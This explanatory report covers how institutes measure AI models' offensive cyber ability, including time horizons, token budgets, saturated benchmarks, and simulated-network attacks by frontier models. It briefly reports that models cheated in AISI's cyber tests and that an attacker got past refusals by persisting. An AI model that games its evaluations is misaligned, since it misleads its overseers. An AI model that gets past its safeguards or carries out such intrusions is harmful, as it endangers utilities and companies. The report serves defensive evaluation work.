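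AISI has published little about the expert tier since then. In a July post, it reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the 70 tasks as the strongest closed models of February 2026, at all four levels of difficulty. Its September report on GPT-6 Astra covered unauthorised attacks, not skill at these tasks.

### From scores to a time horizon

A score of 71% is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, and it can't rise above 100% however good models become. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. It expresses ability as a length of task, in the time that a human expert would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks about eight times each. Models succeeded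 less often at tasks that took people longer. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is 50%.

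Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of task length matter. Going from five minutes to ten reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from five hours to ten. With natural logarithms, the formula can be rearranged to give those odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1.

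AISI usually reports the 80% horizon. If a model's 80% horizon is 16 minutes and β is 1, the model would succeed half the time at 64-minute tasks and 20% of the time at tasks of a little over four hours. The 80% horizon can therefore understate the danger, because an attacker who can retry may accept much lower odds. Five independent attempts at 20% each give a 67% chance of at least one success, though a model that fails for the same reason every time would gain less from retrying.

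AISI also fits a logistic curve, but in a slightly different form from METR's. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, describes a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". A penalty in such a fit limits extreme values, which helps when a model solves almost everything. Token-censoring presumably means counting a success only if the model reached it within a given token budget, so one long run can supply results for several smaller budgets. AISI did not publish the equation, so it is unclear how much the penalty affects the newest models' horizons.

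### How fast the horizon is growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its worked example. AISI estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The difference matters more the further ahead one looks. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth gives:

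- 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes, if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months
- 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes, if it doubles every 8 months

After two years the results would be about nine hours and just over two hours. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast for the best models, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model at hacking in its time.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

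The estimate is based on few models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of them. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also found rapid growth when it applied METR's method to hacking tasks, with ten security professionals as its human comparison, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

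| Estimate | Kind of task | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to late 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview |

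The levels also roughly agree. Lyptus found that the best models of February 2026 succeeded half the time at tasks of about three hours. Dividing by four to six, METR's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, gives an 80% horizon of 30 to 45 minutes. AISI estimated around 40 minutes for an unnamed recent frontier model with a similar token budget.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all the estimates measure difficulty by human time and would share any fault in that measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the measure on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult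 for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Nobody has shown that AISI's hacking tasks have the same flat stretch. If they do, part of the growth in 2025 was easier than it seemed, and growth should have slowed once time horizons passed half an hour. Instead, growth sped up with the models of April 2026.

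The human times are uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Times can also depend heavily on who does the task. In a separate test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. If AISI's times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious, because the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks.

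### What the token cap hides

AISI capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens when it estimated these trends. The cap lets it compare models from different years on equal terms, and it also made the newest models fail often enough for AISI to calculate a horizon. But AISI's other work shows that the newest models can do much more than their capped results suggest.

AISI and Irregular, which tests models for AI developers and governments, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. The paper compared older models with models from November 2025 and found that the newer ones could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate AISI measured by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million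 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues later examined ten models from April 2025 to April 2026, all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time they take a person. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that fails them may only have run out of tokens.

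Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon of the best models in AISI's summer analysis from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would double it about every 2.9 months.

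The smaller budget is the wrong one for judging risk because attackers can afford more. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. However, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May, so unless AISI had added longer ones by the summer, the 14-hour horizon was extrapolated beyond any task that the models attempted.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In tests that AISI published in December 2025, its engineers spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold and raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens. AISI used a simple scaffold for its horizon estimates, and a determined attacker could also spend two weeks improving one, which is another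 reason to treat the estimates as a lower bound.

### Where the tests run out

To measure a model's time horizon, testers need some tasks that it fails. In May 2026, only six of AISI's tasks took a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. If a model never fails the longest tasks, testers can't tell whether its horizon is 12 hours or 100, so AISI gave both models very wide upper margins of error.

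These perfect scores are hard to reconcile with the two-hour horizon that AISI later reported for the best models under the same cap. The models probably still failed some shorter tasks. The formula assumes that success can only fall as tasks get longer, so a few failures at one-hour tasks lower the estimated horizon even if the model solves everything above eight hours. A time horizon is therefore a useful average, but a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. AISI accepts that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. It also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

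Many hacking tests are now saturated, meaning the best models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. Models' success rate on Irregular's hard tasks rose from almost zero to roughly 60%. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered the public benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has a reason to dismiss free alternatives, but AISI's results on its private tasks support the same conclusion.

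Institutes test new models before release mainly to find out whether they are far more dangerous than earlier ones. A saturated test cannot show this, though it can still identify weak models.

### The network's joint exercise

If two institutes test the same model with different settings, they may get different scores, and a government that relies on one of those scores could draw the wrong conclusion. The international network of institutes examined this problem in its third joint exercise and published the results in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking.

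AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Australia did not yet have an institute. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the country's contribution to both parts of the exercise to four organisations, including the national science agency's data research arm and the Gradient Institute. The US institute did not take part, although the testers used its software to run one of the two benchmarks.

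*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The testers ran two openly released models, which they called Model E and Model F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). The standard set-up allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

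The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than any setting did. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F's rates were 56.5% and 8.2%. A model's success rate on hacking tasks therefore means little unless we know which tasks it attempted.

More attempts at each task made the average score more certain, but going from five to ten hardly helped. The models were inconsistent across the ten attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. An average hides this inconsistency, so the testers suggested that future exercises also count how many tasks a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The two measures can differ greatly. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would average 20%,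 but would have an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

Model E used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the budget to 5 million brought almost no more successes. The transcripts show that the extra tokens helped little because Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in more than half of its attempts. In one case it wrote repeatedly that it was giving up but did not stop. Model F, by contrast, abandoned about 40% of its failed runs.

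| Other setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Tools | Testers removed the tool for system commands or the one for running Python programs | Scores fell slightly; models found ways round the loss but used many more tokens |
| Instructions | Testers asked for step-by-step reasoning or added an example | No significant effect |

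The account contradicts itself on the effect of temperature. Its detailed results show that Model E performed worse, but its list of key findings names Model F, as does the shorter summary in AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The detailed results are more likely to be right because they include the measurements.

Faults in the test setup caused some failures. The instructions for one Intercode task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the model tried to download a file, but the test environment could not find its web address, although the file opened normally in a browser. Such faults appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A better model might have worked around them, but the institutes warned that the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were.

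The network advised trying out settings on a few tasks first, checking that every task is solvable, and setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. That advice has held up better than the finding about budgets. Seah and colleagues cautioned that more capable models might use extra tokens well, and within a year *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that newer models' success on Cybench did rise with the budget, though unevenly. On a defensive benchmark, spending more brought no meaningful improvement. One benchmark of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that extra money generally helps attackers more than defenders, though it would be worrying if it did.

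### From puzzles to attacks

In an isolated puzzle, the model is told that there is a flaw to find and where to look. The puzzle has no defenders, and failed attempts set off no alarms. A real intruder has to choose a target, decide which of many possible weaknesses is worth the time, and carry out several stages of an attack without anyone noticing. Slater told Axios that current tests measure "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities".

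AISI concedes most of this, including that its narrow tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires and that its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems. Its July comparison also supports the objection. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the less capable Sonnet 4.5 on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also could not tell whether models stalled there because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going.

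But the objection is weaker for simple attacks. Most of the intrusions that agencies described in autumn 2026 exploited old, well-known weaknesses in many organisations at once. For such attacks, reliable and cheap performance at apprentice tasks may matter more than a rare success at expert level. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 20% succeed, a success costs $50. An institute could calculate this from the existing narrow suite, and a hospital or water company would learn more about its likely attackers from the result than from another perfect score on a 12-hour puzzle.

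## Testing whole attacks: simulated networks from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

A model that solves every hacking puzzle may still fail at a whole attack. Irregular created *CyScenarioBench*, a set of longer tests, because it had seen models write code or analyse a network well, then go wrong when they had to put such tasks in order, choose between routes or recover from their own mistakes.

AISI tests the same thing on its simulated networks, or cyber ranges, and has published results for three of them. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network, Cooling Tower is an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is a company network that specialists tried to secure properly. No model had finished an AISI range before April 2026, but by December at least one model had finished each of the three. Only Cooling Tower contains operational technology (OT), and its results are the hardest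 to interpret.

### How a range works

To build a range, engineers connect virtual computers into a network and give them accounts, files and services like those of a real company. In its earlier ranges, AISI also planted a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help.

AISI scores The Last Ones and Cooling Tower by how many steps the model finishes and whether it reaches the final step. McFadyen and colleagues report that, during a run, testers tell the model only whether it has completed the whole attack.

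The two scores can change by very different amounts, because small gains at each step multiply over a long attack. If a model had the same independent chance of success at each of 32 steps, it would finish 30% of its runs with a 96.3% chance per step and 60% with a 98.4% chance. This is a simplification, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry.

AISI gives the newest models up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the cap it uses for most of its time horizons. This includes both what the model reads and what it writes. No model can take in that much text at once. In very similar tests in other fields, McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace the older part of its record with a summary and continue from there.

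### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's earlier study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so both figures are rough.

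The seven models came out between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, finished 1.7 steps on average, while the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, finished 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

The relationship was log-linear, which means that multiplying the budget by a given factor always added about the same number of steps:

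steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million, so its b is roughly 6. Doubling the budget would add nearly two steps, and an attacker can buy a larger budget without any technical skill. But if this trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps, several hundred times the largest budget in the study, and the first complete attack came from a better model instead.

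| Model | Runs and budget | Average steps | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 runs, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs, 100 million tokens | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 runs, 100 million tokens | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 runs, up to 100 million tokens | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 runs, up to 100 million tokens | – | 3 |

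Step counts somewhat overstate the models' progress because the later steps take people longer. The best single run in the seven-model study reached 22 steps, more than two-thirds of the total, but those steps covered only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three runs that finished with others that stalled with most of the work still to do.

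After the first test, Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished twice as many attacks on The Last Ones. With only ten runs each, this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of comparisons. The difference between both versions and Opus 4.6, which never finished, is more convincing because the average number of steps rose as well.

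The April post gives no cost per run. AISI's later cost estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy work out at about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, a full run on The Last Ones would cost around $230. Prices vary between models, but even a few times that amount would be cheap for a criminal gang. A model that finishes three runs in ten would average between three and four runs per success.

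The result matters mainly for infrastructure operators' office networks. Many small utilities and public bodies have weakly defended office networks, and an intruder who takes one over can steal data, encrypt it or prompt a precautionary shutdown, as happened at Colonial Pipeline. The Last Ones has no pumps or turbines, so it gives no evidence that a model could move from the office network into the plant.

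### Cooling Tower and the industrial steps

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newest models in the seven-model study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish. AISI noted that it got stuck in the office IT sections of the range, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

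In May AISI reported that the newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April result was out of date within weeks, although Anthropic had not released a new model in the meantime. Institutes that test only one early version before release can miss such changes.

AISI didn't explain in its announcement how the model reached the goal in the three successful runs, which affects what the result means. The model may have completed the industrial steps as AISI designed them, which would presumably mean learning how the simulated equipment communicates and sending it commands that change the process. It may instead have bypassed those steps, for example by taking over a computer that already had permission to control the equipment. Or it may have exploited a fault in the simulation that no real plant would share. Two months later, AISI found models cheating in all its cyber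 capability tests, so this last possibility is worth checking.

If the model completed the attack by working through the industrial steps, that would be good evidence that it can work with unfamiliar equipment. Bypassing them would mainly show that it is good at ordinary hacking, which would still be worrying because real attackers take such shortcuts. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran. Since at least March 2026, the group has been attacking industrial controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. It needs no software flaw because it uses the manufacturer's own configuration program.

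Attackers who get that far still have to know which change would do damage. The security company Kaspersky expects AI to make this easier, because industrial firms are asking public models about their OT problems, and attackers may eventually benefit from the knowledge those models accumulate. That depends on whether developers train their models on such conversations, and on whether a model can reproduce what it learned about a particular plant. The worry is reasonable, but it is more about the future than an explanation of Cooling Tower.

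AISI could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the order in which each successful run completed the seven steps. This would give an attacker no information about a real plant. Until then, the three completions show that a model can reach the goal of a small industrial simulation, but not that it can work out how to damage a plant it has never seen.

### Planning an attack on a plant

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Its researchers gave ten models information about targets such as software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to achieve a particular objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan.

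Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, but the other scores are odd. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, less often than the best foreign open-weight model, at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model succeeded 5.2% of the time. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, too many for chance to explain gaps this large.

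Refusals might explain some of the low scores. A capable model that refuses to plan an attack on a water plant may score no better than one that can't plan it. If so, the same models could do much better for someone who got past their safeguards. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check this or compare the results with AISI's.

Frenos's co-founder, Harry Thomas, said the researchers had used a fairly simple set-up and that better software might have raised the scores. That is plausible, since AISI found the same with its own hacking tests, but Frenos sells security and so also has a commercial interest in alarming results.

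The larger limitation is that the models only wrote plans. A complete plan can still fail because a password has changed, a safety system trips or an operator notices an odd reading. Frenos's tests are evidence that some models know enough about industrial systems to be useful to an attacker, which was in doubt after Monterrey, but they don't show that a model could carry out the plan. Cooling Tower does test whether models can carry out an attack, but it isn't clear that it tests the industrial part.

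Both tests count only successes, so they may understate the danger to a working plant. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service, as Sabin notes. A model that finished two of Cooling Tower's seven steps would score poorly, but a failed attempt at the third could still stop a real process.

### Zero Energy

AISI's third range had no planned route for the model to find. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

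Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it most fully. The company keeps its general business, network management and research in three separate Windows environments, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control another. It signs or encrypts internal traffic and reserves a computer for the most sensitive administrative work. Security software on its machines looks for malicious activity.

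The models began with a connection to the network but no password. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research environment and prove it by retrieving a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, but gave them no further guidance. Without a planned route, there are no set steps to count, so each run either succeeds or fails.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
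|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

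GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row don't prove that it never fails, since a model that failed a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of such a streak. But luck is unlikely to explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. Because every Astra run succeeded, its cost per success was the same as its cost per run.

According to Constantin, AISI carried out the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model. The runs would have taken about a week one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises this as a service. An attacker could also run several copies of a model against different companies.

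The models worked in a way that was new to AISI's ranges, forming theories about how the protected services behaved, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. A model that only recognises known weaknesses would have found little to use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

SpecterOps, the builder, has a commercial interest in impressive results for OpenAI's cyber models. On 5 November, five days before the GPT-6.2 Astra test began, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use those models in its security services. However, AISI ran the tests, and it is easy to verify that a model retrieved the right password data, so the partnership is a weak reason to doubt the completions.

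Zero Energy contains no OT, but it is relevant to infrastructure because its three environments are separated from one another. A well-run utility also separates its office network from the one that controls its equipment. The models' success suggests that such separation may not hold when it depends mainly on accounts and permissions. It is weaker evidence about plants that allow almost no connections between the two networks, or that allow data to flow only out of the control network.

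### What the tests left out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. This is the right choice for measuring ability, since otherwise testers can't tell whether a model is unable to attack or is refusing to. But the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get past its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

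That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep asking. If each new attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The attacker in the Mexican campaign got past Claude's refusals by persisting. But getting a complete intrusion is much harder than getting one answer, because a long attack needs the model's help at hundreds of points and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky.

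The second omission is defenders. The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its machines, but it had no security team watching the alerts and no person or AI that could remove the intruder.

How much this matters depends on the organisation. In tests made public in August 2026, CISA specialists broke into two critical infrastructure organisations to check their defences, and gained the highest level of control over the main network at both. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). A range without defenders was a fairly accurate model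 of the other organisation.

eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the team that noticed the intrusion isolated all three infected computers within 20 minutes, forcing CISA's specialists to abandon their original route. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took about 16 times as long, so a team that quick could have stopped the model well before it finished if one of its early actions had raised an alarm. But when CISA's specialists resumed the test on the assumption that an intruder was already inside, they still reached privileged systems through badly configured accounts and cloud services, without needing a zero-day. Two organisations are a tiny sample, but the results suggest that ordinary mistakes still leave infrastructure operators open to much simpler attacks than the ones AISI saw.

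Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the think tank RAND similarly argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that useful assessments will probably have to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. An institute would therefore have to report the defenders' skill along with the model's score for its results from different years to be comparable.

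The models also did not have to gain their own first foothold in either network. In The Last Ones, they started inside the network. In Zero Energy, AISI meant them to start outside the protected part and work inwards through exposed machines, but a misconfigured router let them pass off their connections as internal ones. They could then reach the protected services without first breaking into the exposed machines, so the completions are poor evidence that the models could have entered Zero Energy from outside.

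The error matters less for the rest of the result, because the models still had to defeat the protected services once they could reach them, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Specialists spent five months securing a small network with the NCSC's help and still left a way round part of its defences, so a company with thousands of machines and a few overworked administrators has probably left more gaps.

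Zorz lists further differences that made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company's network. A Windows feature that protects stored log-in secrets was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. This may have helped the models, whose goal was to obtain a scrambled password, but AISI did not measure by how much. The computers also lacked security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards.

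In other ways the range was harder than most real targets. It had no staff to trick with phishing emails and no forgotten old servers, which are among the easiest ways into a real company. It was also much smaller than most companies' networks and ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for log-ins and security. Attacks on those services need other techniques, and Zero Energy doesn't show whether the models can carry them out. In July David Slater of Armadin told Axios that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Zero Energy came closer to measuring this than any earlier AISI range, but his objection still applies.

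### What counts as a hardened target

Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra at first seem to contradict AISI's. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

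Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but the two results are compatible. Many of Irregular's challenges require the model to defeat a single product, such as a database or a phone. In a network, an intruder who can't break one service can try another, or combine small weaknesses in several. On Zero Energy, the models did combine what they learned from different systems. Zero Energy also had one important protection switched off. AISI called the range hardened because it was much better secured than its predecessors, which is a lower standard than having every available defence in place.

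In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found a serious flaw in a widely used database program that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It found another in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. Irregular had turned off a layer of the browser's protection, so in normal use an attacker would need a second flaw to exploit this one. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to those responsible for the software.

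The model did better on challenges that Irregular had rated hard (39%) than on those rated medium (30%), which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model. This is a problem for any institute that wants to build a range that stays difficult, and it may help explain why AISI expected Zero Energy to do so for longer.

Irregular's short tests of whether a model can evade detection help show how much the missing defenders might matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was hardly better at staying hidden, although it was much better at breaking in. If that also holds on a whole network, a good security team might catch it more often than the Zero Energy results suggest. The overall trend is still steeply upwards. In Irregular's longer attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%,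 compared with 27% for its predecessor.

OpenAI used evidence of this kind to decide how dangerous its models are. Its safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyber ability, which a model can reach in either of two ways, as OpenAI explains:

- finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and writing working attacks on them, without human help
- inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

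OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical". Constantin reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch in November, and that AISI said its own Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the threshold.

Irregular's results fall short of the first test, because GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws but could not break fully hardened targets. The case for the rating therefore rests mainly on the second test. Zero Energy is good evidence that the models meet it, since they devised their own attacks and finished them every time. The main doubt is whether the target counts as "hardened", given the router mistake, the missing protection and the fact that no one was there to respond. The threshold is meant to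 decide how strict a model's safeguards should be, so OpenAI was sensible not to wait until a model had beaten a perfectly defended network. But the rating does not mean that anyone has shown these models breaking into a power station.

### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its interpretation of the results on 1 December, the same day as AISI. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the post as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and summarises the advice to organisations as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

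A week earlier the NCSC had said that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the AI-driven attacks it had seen. Both statements can be right, because the attacks in autumn 2026 mostly used cheap models and old weaknesses, while Zero Energy shows what the best models can do without safeguards. Its results are a forecast of what defenders will face once attackers have models that good, either by getting past the safeguards or by using an open-weight equivalent.

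Extending the warning to "all organisations" goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since AISI didn't test a cloud-based network or one with a team monitoring it. But most organisations are likely to be worse protected than Zero Energy in the respects AISI tested. In November the NCSC had blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses, and whether a model could beat an excellent defence is hardly relevant to them.

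The advice only partly fits the test results. Reducing exposure to the internet makes it harder to get in, but the models largely skipped that stage in Zero Energy. Fast repairs close known flaws, but the models also developed new techniques. Zero Energy's most obvious omission was a defender to notice the intruder and respond during the five or more hours each attack took, so the results support better monitoring at least as strongly.

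Utilities can follow the advice on patching software more easily in their offices than in their plants, where an update may mean halting the process. Plants therefore have to rely more on the barrier around their control networks and on staff who can operate the equipment by hand.

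## The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 and the lag of open-weight models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can never withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards, as it could with a closed model. Anyone can then train their own copy to stop refusing harmful requests, and this is often easy.

AISI therefore tests open-weight models separately, to measure how long they take to match the hacking ability of the best closed models. It treats this lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with closed models before attackers can download an equally capable model. The lag is only a rough guide to the time defenders have. Attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait, and a utility without access to the best closed models can't make full use of the delay.

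Open-weight models also tend to be cheap. In July 2026 AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the three on the range.

### What AISI and CAISI found

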